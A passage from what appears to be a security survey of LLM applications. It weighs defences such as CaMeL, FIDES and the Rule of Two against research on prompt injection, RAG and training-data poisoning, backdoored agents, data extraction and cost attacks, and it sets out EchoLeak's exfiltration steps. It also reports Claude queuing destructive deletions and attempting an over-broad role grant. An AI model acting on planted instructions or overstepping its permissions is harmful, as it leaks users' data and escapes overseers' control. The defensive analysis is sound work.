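| Put a false statement or a malicious link in the reply | Succeeds unless another check covers it |
| Make a summary leave out a warning | Succeeds |

The policy also blocks some legitimate replies. If the stranger asks for a price that appears only in last month's internal correspondence, the tags block the reply unless the user approves it or somebody has marked the price as public. CaMeL is still more useful than the rule that David C passed on, which gives an assistant reading a stranger's message only the stranger's privileges, because CaMeL lets the assistant search the mailbox and applies the restriction when information is about to leave.

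The original request, "deal with my new messages", is harder because the planning model would have to write its program without knowing whether the messages contain invitations, invoices or complaints. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian disagree, because an approval or a changed deadline in an email often should change what an agent does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues seem right about narrow requests. CaMeL would have defeated the forged-thread attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, since a user who asked only for a summary would get a program with no sending step. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian have the better argument for an assistant that is supposed to act on what it reads.

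### FIDES and the price of policy checks

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), handles more of these open-ended tasks. It keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time, but labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result inherits the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one email and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both, and the summary is untrusted if either email is.

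If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation, FIDES hides the data in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable on without reading its contents, read them and accept the stricter label for the rest of the task, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against two main policies. The first forbids actions with consequences that result from untrusted data, and the second allows information to go only to people permitted to read it.

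Restricting a quarantined model's answers makes some data-dependent tasks possible. The model can read a message and choose from a short list such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward". A policy may then let the agent act on the choice, because the list limits what an attacker can do. An attacker could still cause an unwanted meeting, but could not add a new action.

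Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* with GPT-4o and one fixed attack. The table gives the number of successful injections and the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
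| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks provide the guarantee, and the hidden variables let the agent complete more tasks under those checks. Costa and colleagues highlight that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent when both enforce policies. Averaged over the four applications, however, task completion falls from about 84% for an agent with no protection to 50% for FIDES.

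The loss in completed tasks depends on the type of task. In the Workspace tests, which cover email, FIDES completed 59% of tasks and the unprotected agent completed 75%. Only 5% of those tasks require the agent to choose its actions after reading data, compared with 44% in banking, where a typical task is to read a bill and pay it. A better model also helps, as the reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68% by handling the variables more skilfully.

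The zeros need qualification. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so their labels fitted the test, whereas a real developer has to label data without knowing where the next attack will appear. They also did not count attacks that only altered text, or actions that the policies permitted. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke a policy, which is what the design is meant to guarantee. FIDES also does not stop an attacker from inferring information from the sequence of tool calls. For example, if an assistant replies only when the mailbox mentions a merger, an attacker who sees a reply learns that the mailbox mentions one.

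Still, this is a different kind of evidence from a filter's score, because rewording an email may get it past a filter but does not change its label. An attacker has to find a mislabelled source, a gap in a policy or a bug in the software, and engineers know how to look for those.

### Successors in 2026

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an agent with a formally verified interpreter, tested on *AgentDojo*'s banking tasks with a subset of CaMeL's policies. The comparison revealed gaps in CaMeL's defences, and some kinds of task could be completed only with less strict rules. CaMeL runs the developer's policies when the program reaches a tool call. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it starts.

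*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents that exchange messages. It reports that having to document the exact format of every tool's output is a practical obstacle. The documentation is needed because CaMeL's planning model must write code to handle a tool's result before seeing it, whereas an ordinary agent can read the result and adapt. The researchers consider this a small, one-time job for a developer. It may be harder for an application that connects to many outside tools through MCP and does not control how they change.

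### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most developers will not write an interpreter, but they can use two rules of thumb as a quicker check. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three by design. An agent with this combination can read an attacker's instruction, find a secret and send it out.

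The trifecta addresses only data theft, so it misses other kinds of attack. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red changed prices on a vending machine without needing any private data. Developers can also overlook a channel through which data can leave. An assistant with no sending tool can still leak data if it displays images from web addresses that the model writes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

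- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, it should have supervision from a person or some other reliable check. The vending machine agent would probably have failed this test, since it took requests from strangers, had access to a shop's prices and could change them.

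Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Each version has a weakness. A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message that still contains the hidden text. An assistant without access to private mail is of little use for handling mail, and could still send a convincing scam. A trusted recipient can also be the target. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an injected email that asks the user's coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert.

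Counting properties per session can also miss untrusted text carried over from an earlier session. If an assistant saves a note while reading strangers' mail and loads it later, the new session contains untrusted text but appears to have only B and C. A developer would need to track where the note came from, as FIDES does with labels.

Meta acknowledges that the rule leaves other risks, including false information in an agent's answers, mistakes made without an attacker, and users who blindly confirm a warning. The rule is most useful early in design, when a developer can still drop a feature. It is weakest for products that need all three properties, because it then relies on supervision.

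### What researchers have measured about least privilege

Nearly all the guidance recommends least privilege, but few experiments isolate its effect. Costa and colleagues came closest when they tested a defence called Tool Filter. Before the agent reads any data, the model lists the tools the task needs, and the software withdraws the others. This defence uses no labels or second model, and it cut successful injections by 87%, from 152 to 20. In the Slack tests they fell from 60 to 6, and in the banking tests from 48 to 10.

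The remaining successful attacks presumably came mostly from tasks that needed the same tools as the attack. For example, if the user asks for a reply, the filter has to leave the sending tool in place. The test also used a fixed attack. In addition, the model's own choice of tools is less dependable than a permission set by an administrator. The result supports OWASP's advice to remove unneeded tools, but it provides little evidence about narrower permissions within a tool, such as a limit on which folders an assistant may search.

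A better way to test permissions is to assume that the attacker has already fooled the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the malicious tool call directly into the agent's run, so the outcome depends mainly on the software that enforces the permissions, and the test stays useful when attackers learn to write more persuasive emails. Some of these attacks fail even without a defence, for example because the agent has not yet loaded the data that the attacker wants.

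Users also tend to widen permissions over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting the coding agent run certain shell commands without asking. 5% had rules that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Users may therefore loosen a strict default if it interrupts them often enough.

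### How carefully people approve requests

Human approval appears in OWASP's lists, the government advice and Meta's rule. Its value depends on whether people read what they approve, and Anthropic's figures suggest they often don't. Claude Code's users approved 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran a controlled study, in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

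The testers were not protecting their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Developers might be more careful with a live database. But the test environment doesn't easily explain the decline within a session, because it stayed the same throughout. The decline fits the common worry that people who see frequent prompts get used to clicking through them.

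Anthropic's alternative, the Auto Mode classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, and the commands were obvious ones. On a harder set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, an earlier version of the classifier let 17% through. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. In a separate test by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

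Anthropic borrows from the dual-model pattern by showing the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. The classifier therefore doesn't directly read instructions planted in a hostile web page, or a fooled agent's justifications for its actions. The classifier is still a model and can be wrong, so Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

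That recommendation makes sense only if users review these requests more carefully than they click through ordinary approval prompts. When Claude Code presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. Many of those rejections may have concerned the quality of the work rather than its safety, but they show that people read plans more closely than single commands. An email assistant could therefore send routine replies to known contacts without asking, and ask only when a policy blocks something, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even then a vigilant user might miss data hidden in non-printing characters, and reviewing a draft by voice is much harder than on a screen.

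### Whether restricting agents makes them less safe

Larry Maccherone objects to OWASP's 2026 list on the grounds that restricting an agent makes it worse at repairing its own security gaps. The same objection applies to most of these designs. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency — pointed at the right thing". He expects agent security to resemble site reliability engineering, which keeps large services running through monitoring and fast recovery.

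Some of the evidence supports him. FIDES with policy checks left half of *AgentDojo*'s ordinary tasks undone, and a repair agent under the same restrictions would probably leave some faults unrepaired. The study of permission prompts also supports his complaint about adding more approval steps.

But fast recovery works only for reversible damage. A team cannot recall a confidential message from a stranger's inbox the way it can restore a deleted file from a backup. Agents also misjudge repairs when no attacker is involved. In one case that Anthropic reports, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress, a mistake that more agency would have made worse.

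Dave Hayes prefers to rely on deterministic permissions. He would give an agent credentials that reach only what it needs, expire quickly and can be revoked, and would spend less on hardening the model's inputs. Another of Anthropic's cases shows the advantage. When someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch, but an account without the power to grant that role would have stopped the action every time.

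A repair agent can still find faults under deterministic permissions. It can have broad read access to code and logs, and it can write a fix and run tests in a separate copy of the system. A separate program can then decide whether the fix goes live. Logs may contain text from attackers, so the agent should have no way to send data out while it reads them.

Waiting for tests or a person delays repairs, and if a fault needs repair within seconds, the delay could do more damage than a bad fix. For those cases, an operator can decide beforehand which repairs the agent may make alone, such as restarting a service or returning to the previous version, and make sure each one is easy to reverse.

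## Experiments on poisoned data, leaks, false output and running costs

Permissions can stop an assistant from sending a confidential file to a stranger, but they can't help it judge whether a document is true. Even under CaMeL, a false statement in an email can end up in the reply. Several of the other risks OWASP lists also need no injected instruction. A model can repeat private text it memorised in training, a coding assistant can recommend software that doesn't exist, and a web page can make a model do expensive, useless work. Researchers have demonstrated all of these attacks, but they have tested the recommended controls much less.

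### False documents in a RAG store

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed how an attacker can plant false answers in the documents that a RAG system searches. The attacker chooses a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook". For the attack to work, the search must select the planted text from millions of others, and the text must lead the model to give the wrong answer.

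The researchers wrote a separate part of the text for each condition. To make the text believable, they asked GPT-4 for a passage of about 30 words supporting the wrong answer. In this example, the passage says that Cook left Apple in 2024 to run OpenAI. They tested each passage on a model and generated another if the model didn't give the wrong answer. It took about two attempts on average to get a passage that worked. To get the text retrieved, they put the question itself in front of the passage, because an exact copy is the closest match to the question. The attacker needs no access to the search software or the model.

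The table shows why both parts matter, with results for Google's PaLM 2 using a store of about 2.7 million genuine texts.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that came from the attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question followed by false passage | 96% | 97% |

Across eight models and three sets of questions, the full attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. The attacker planted five texts for each chosen question, so 100 questions took 500 texts, and the success rates apply only to the chosen questions. Other writers often leave this out. Gulyamov and colleagues, for example, write that five crafted documents can manipulate AI responses 90% of the time, which sounds as though five documents could corrupt a whole system.

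The test also favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five texts per question, so the five planted texts usually left no room for a true one. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more texts, and its success rate fell to between 52% and 72% against agents that could search several times.

A later attack, described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needed only one planted text per question. The text states that many sources are outdated and that the latest data confirm the attacker's answer. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested this attack on GPT-5-mini with 921 questions for which the ordinary search also found correct evidence. The table compares the attack with an unoptimised false passage. The last two columns count only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack.

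| Design | Correct without an attack | Plain false passage succeeded | Crafted text succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG: one search, ten passages | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate between ten models, one per passage | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive model that reads whole articles | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

In ordinary RAG, one persuasive planted text usually outweighed the other nine passages. The recursive design did best, but it read about 2,600 passages per question, so Korn cannot tell whether its reasoning was better or the planted text was more outnumbered. The debate design often gave no definite answer even without an attack.

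Many experiments leave out two obstacles that attackers face in real systems. These systems cut long documents into chunks, which can split a planted text in two, and users rarely word a question exactly as the attacker expected. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that *PoisonedRAG* and three similar attacks were much less effective under these conditions, and that rewording the question cut their success by a further 40% to 50%. The researchers then trained a model to write texts that survive both problems. Rewording the question cut the success of these texts by only 7%, and they worked 86% to 92% of the time across several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

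The size of the store matters too. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report success rates of 61% to 91% for a single planted document that tells a story about why experts changed their minds. But they used small open models, and for one set of questions the store held at most 127 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million, so the planted documents had little competition.

#### Planting text on the open web

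Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence the answers of an assistant that searches the web. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published one page on each of 56 topics about which the web had little reliable content, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42.3% when it was on a site with medium or high visibility. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a page carried a warning about it. Sceptical questions helped only slightly. The appearance rates count any mention of the page, including a bare link, so they are not comparable with the share of wrong answers in *PoisonedRAG*.

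An attacker can add text to a page that assistants already use for popular topics. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that research agents kept returning to the same Reddit threads and similar pages, however the user worded the question. The researchers simulated the attack without changing the real pages, adding as few as 13 words to one search result. When the search returned the altered text, the agents' reports mentioned the attacker's product 38% to 51% of the time.

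Fabricated data can also mislead AI agents that do scientific work. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), a single fabricated dataset led research agents to report false findings without any caveat in 49.56% of runs. The rate was 62.0% for Gemini, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex.

#### Whether the recommended controls work

OWASP is right to treat the document store as a separate target. In its entry on vectors and embeddings, it recommends access controls, data from trusted sources, checks on new documents, and logs. Restricting who can add documents is the most direct of these defenses, because every attack on a RAG store described here assumes that the attacker can write to it. For the same reason, the experiments don't measure how well that restriction works. It should stop outsiders from adding text to a company handbook, but it can't protect a store that automatically includes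 incoming email.

Content checks have done poorly in researchers' tests. Removing duplicate texts did nothing to stop *PoisonedRAG*, and a filter for unnatural writing could catch the planted texts only by rejecting many genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues blocked the attack on research agents by dropping all user-written pages, but the agents' reports got worse.

A defence can also cause errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, asked the same questions with and without poisoned documents, and with and without a defence. Existing defences prevented some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared without them. If a defence stops 20 wrong answers and causes five others, the attack success rate reflects only the net improvement of 15.

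All this also complicates the advice in OWASP's 2025 list to use RAG as a remedy for misinformation. OWASP recommends it because a model invents less when it has good documents to draw on. That is reasonable for a well-kept document store, but a model that a developer connects to the open web may make fewer mistakes of its own and instead repeat lies that other people have published.

### Poisoned training data

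An attacker can also publish text for a model developer to collect as training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in October 2025. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

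Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns to associate the trigger with random text produces gibberish whenever the phrase appears and otherwise behaves normally. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. A hundred documents were not enough to create it, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

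The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned finished models. In these experiments, the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour that does little damage. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

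A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor. The researchers poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to teach the models to follow instructions and use a command line. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which a victim's own request could easily include. When the agent saw the trigger, it was meant to download and run the attacker's script.

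With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command for 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest for 13.1%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned agents almost never produced the command without the trigger and did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer who ran those tests would not notice the backdoor.

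These results do not show that 250 documents are enough to cause harmful actions. In this experiment, 0.1% of the data was about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. At the lowest rate the researchers tried, which came to about 500,000 tokens, the largest agent still sometimes produced the command.

Studies conflict on whether poisoning persists more in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), comments planted in public discussions made models favour one of two competing names, and later training removed more of the effect from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The findings may differ because a mild preference is easier to train away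 than a specific response to a trigger. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend reliably predicts how those would behave.

OWASP's entry on poisoning describes the danger accurately and advises developers to track where data comes from, vet suppliers and look for anomalies. Experiments provide little evidence of how well these measures work. According to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), earlier studies mostly assumed that poisoned samples went straight into training, and did not check whether they would survive the quality filters that developers normally use. Those studies may therefore overstate the danger.

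A company that rents a model for its email assistant can't inspect the model's training data, but it can limit the assistant's tools, which works against a backdoor as it does against a prompt injection.

### Leaks from models, prompts and embeddings

In November 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that they could extract training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced memorised text, including people's contact details. With queries that cost about $200, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, which they confirmed by finding the same text in a large collection of web data.

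The numbers are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now old, and are a poor guide to current models, but the lesson about controls has dated less. ChatGPT's safety training made the model appear to have memorised very little, when it had only made the memorised text harder to extract. Blocking the request to repeat a word would stop this attack, but the model would still contain the memorised text.

OWASP's advice to remove private data before training deals with the cause of leaks. Removing duplicates also helps. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that language models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Both measures help a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' records, but a company that rents a finished model can only choose its supplier and keep its own data out of future training.

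#### System prompts

NIST's figure for extracting system prompts with fixed questions comes from a 2023 study by Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito. A model may generate a plausible but false prompt when asked for the real one, so the researchers asked in several ways and compared the answers. Answers that agreed were probably genuine.

They also tested a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt. An attacker could get around the filter by asking for the prompt in a different form, for example with a symbol between every two words. This supports OWASP's 2026 advice to keep secrets out of hidden context. Gulyamov and colleagues report that system prompts often contain access keys and internal web addresses.

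#### Embeddings

In 2023, John Morris and colleagues showed that software can often recover text from its embedding, a list of numbers that developers sometimes treat as a safe substitute for the text because people can't read it. Their program starts with a guess at the text, then repeatedly corrects it by comparing its embedding with the stolen one. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Longer passages were much harder to recover word for word, but the program also recovered people's names from clinical notes.

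The attack needs the stolen embeddings and access to the model that produced them. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues relaxed the second requirement by translating embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, and could then infer sensitive facts about the documents.

OWASP's 2025 list correctly names recovering text from embeddings as an attack, and the risk supports its advice on access control. A company should protect a database of embeddings as carefully as the original documents. Morris and colleagues also tested adding a little random noise to each embedding as a defense. This made the text much harder to recover and hardly affected searches, but they did not train an attacker to cope with the noise.

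#### Leaks outside the application

Some leaks happen on the supplier's servers or on the way to the user. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, describe how attackers can infer another customer's prompts from the timing of a shared cache, or work out encrypted answers from the lengths of data packets. The developer of an email assistant can't fix either with a better prompt or a filter on the model's output.

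### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries. A coding assistant sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. If an attacker registers the invented name and uploads malicious code under it, the next programmer who follows the same recommendation installs that code. This supply-chain attack relies on the assistant's false output and requires no access to the model or the victim's computer.

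In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked every recommended package against the registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

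An attacker needs the mistake to be predictable, so the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name recurred in all ten runs, and 39% of the names never reappeared. An attacker can therefore prompt a popular assistant repeatedly and register the names that recur.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, had already tried this harmlessly by registering an empty package under "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept inventing. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems that copy or scan new packages probably made some of these downloads, so the number of people at risk was smaller. But at least one large company, Alibaba, had put the false name in its installation instructions.

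These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, invented only 3.59% of its packages. Newer models may do better, and a coding agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation works and the agent gets no such error. When an agent installs packages without asking, the programmer also has no chance to notice an odd name first.

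OWASP's 2025 list accurately describes this attack, in which someone registers a package name that models invent, as an example in its misinformation entry. The suggested controls include RAG, fine-tuning, and checking the output automatically or by hand. Spracklen and colleagues tested the first two. Fine-tuning worked best and brought one model's rate of invented package names below 3%, but the model then wrote worse code. Checking that a package exists is easy, but it protects only against names that nobody has registered yet. A list of packages the company has already approved would stop the attack whatever the model recommends, but programmers would have to wait whenever they needed a new one.

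### Attacks on running costs

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the developer usually pays for every token in those steps. In *OverThink* (2025), Abhinav Kumar and colleagues showed how a third party can increase that bill. They hid a difficult but harmless puzzle, such as a Sudoku, in a web page that the model would read while answering an ordinary question. The model worked on the puzzle and then answered the user's question correctly, so the user noticed at most a delay.

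The attack made models use up to 18 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of questions and up to 46 times as many on another. The tests used early reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the exact multiples are out of date. Attackers still have an incentive, because developers still pay by the token and a puzzle planted once can reach every assistant that reads the page.

Suppose an answer normally uses 1,000 reasoning tokens, and a million tokens cost $10. Ten thousand answers then cost $100. If each answer uses 46 times as many tokens, the bill rises to $4,600 for the same number of requests. This supports OWASP's 2026 move to token limits and spending caps.

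A cap on tokens limits the bill, but experiments have not settled how high to set it. If the developer of an email assistant caps answers at 2,000 tokens, the attack can at most double the normal cost in this example. The same cap would cut off the answer to an honest user's difficult question, and an attacker could use it to make the assistant fail on every message that contains a puzzle. A filter could remove obvious puzzles from incoming text, but attackers can disguise them. Academic work offers little help with this trade-off, since availability and cost, together with two other neglected goals, account for only 13.3% of the studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed.

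The same OWASP entry covers copying models. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using detailed probabilities that the service returned with its answers. This was far from a working copy, but OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The experiment directly supports OWASP's advice to limit access to such probabilities, although only the model's supplier can apply it.

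## What incident records and company surveys show

Experiments show what attackers can do to an LLM application under conditions that researchers choose, but evidence of what has happened to applications in use comes mostly from incident records and surveys. OWASP used incident records for the first time in its 2026 list, and the records differed sharply from the practitioners' vote on prompt injection, the top-ranked risk. This difference has several possible explanations, and the records alone are not enough to determine which is right.

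### How OWASP used its incident records

According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and built classifiers to sort them by risk. 6,639 records had enough detail to sort, and the other 1,075 (about 14%) were left out.

What counts as an "incident" depends on the database. Vulnerability databases list flaws in particular products, even if a researcher found the flaw and no attacker ever used it. Harm databases list events, often taken from press reports, and many involve no attacker. For example, a chatbot giving someone dangerous medical advice belongs in a harm database but seldom in a vulnerability database.

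When flaw records and harm reports are combined, a problem's share of the total depends on how many records come from each source. Suppose, as an invented example, that misinformation accounts for 2% of flaw records and 30% of harm reports. With 5,000 flaw records and 1,000 harm reports, it makes up 400 of 6,000 records, or about 7%. With 3,000 of each, it makes up 960, or 16%. Its share more than doubles even though its rate within each source stays the same.

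*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), an open dataset released in June, shows how broad such a collection can be. It assigns 7,725 "real-world & research incidents", including deepfakes, to OWASP's categories. A deepfake may do great harm, but the developer of an email assistant can usually learn nothing from it about securing the assistant. The related software package, *genai incidents*, draws on several public databases and merges duplicates, which matters because a famous case may appear in all of them. The dataset is almost the same size as OWASP's, but that does not show that OWASP used it.

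The table summarises the agreements and disagreements that Invicti reports between the vote and the incidents.

| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Fully agrees with the record | Fully agrees with the vote | 2 |
| Excessive agency | High | High | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

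According to Invicti, misinformation had the widest gap on the list. Michael Bargury of Zenity focused instead on excessive agency. He told OWASP that expert judgement and the record agreed most clearly on this risk, and that businesses should therefore start there. The advice is sensible, but Zenity sells agent security products that address this problem.

If prompt injection fell outside the top ten by incidents, at least ten other risks had more incidents. OWASP's list has only nine other entries, so at least one of those ten risks is not on it, assuming that OWASP ranked the incidents by the same kind of category as its list.

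### Why a plain average of ranks does not work

The simplest way to combine the vote with the incident count is to average each risk's two ranks, using OWASP's weights of three-quarters and one-quarter:

combined rank = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank by incidents

Prompt injection came first in the vote and no higher than eleventh by incidents, so its combined rank is at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). If sensitive information disclosure came second on both measures, its combined rank is 2.0, and it would have taken first place. If excessive agency also came third on both, its combined rank is 3.0, and prompt injection could have finished third at best.

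OWASP must therefore have used another rule or made a judgement. It may have combined scores from 0 to 1, which, unlike ranks, preserve the size of a lead. With the highest possible vote score and an incident score of 0, prompt injection would get 0.75. If disclosure had an incident score of 0.8, it would finish second only if its vote score were below about 0.73, because 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.8 is about 0.75. Prompt injection would need to have won the vote by a wide margin, which is quite possible.

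OWASP may instead have sorted the risks into tiers. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that a quarter weight can move an entry "by a tier" when the vote and the evidence are far apart. If voters had put prompt injection alone in the highest tier, a low incident count could have moved it down to the next tier, and its vote could still have kept it ahead of disclosure there. "Fully agree" might then mean that the vote and the data put disclosure in the same tier, though not necessarily in second place on both.

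Third, the leaders may have kept prompt injection first because they had a reason to distrust its low incident count. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and incidents determined every final rank, which makes such a decision unlikely. If the leaders did discount the data, first place rests on the vote alone, whereas under a scoring rule the incident data could in principle have changed it. OWASP could settle the question by publishing the formula and each risk's two scores.

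### Flaws found by researchers and attacks with victims

A count also doesn't show how different the cases are. Some of the best-known are demonstrations in which nobody is known to have been harmed.

#### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using its user's mail and files. The attack closely resembles the stranger's email to the email assistant. It worked in these steps:

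1. The attacker sends the victim an email. The instructions in it read as though they were meant for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.
2. The victim later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot's document search finds the email and copies it into the context window.
3. The model follows the instructions, picks out sensitive text from the context window and writes it into the web address of an image.
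4. Microsoft's software removes outside links from answers, but it misses this one because the attacker used a less common way of writing it.
5. The victim's browser loads the image. A content security policy should have stopped it from contacting the attacker, but the policy allowed some of Microsoft's own addresses, and one of those would fetch outside content on request.

The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which makes it critical. The company fixed it on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

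EchoLeak got past a filter, a link remover and a content security policy. OWASP or Microsoft recommends each of these defenses, but each had a gap. The incident gives only limited support to the advice to use several layers, because a patient attacker could look for the gaps one at a time. Withholding confidential files from the model while a stranger's email was in the context window would have worked however the attacker worded the email or wrote the link.

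#### The GitHub Copilot flaw

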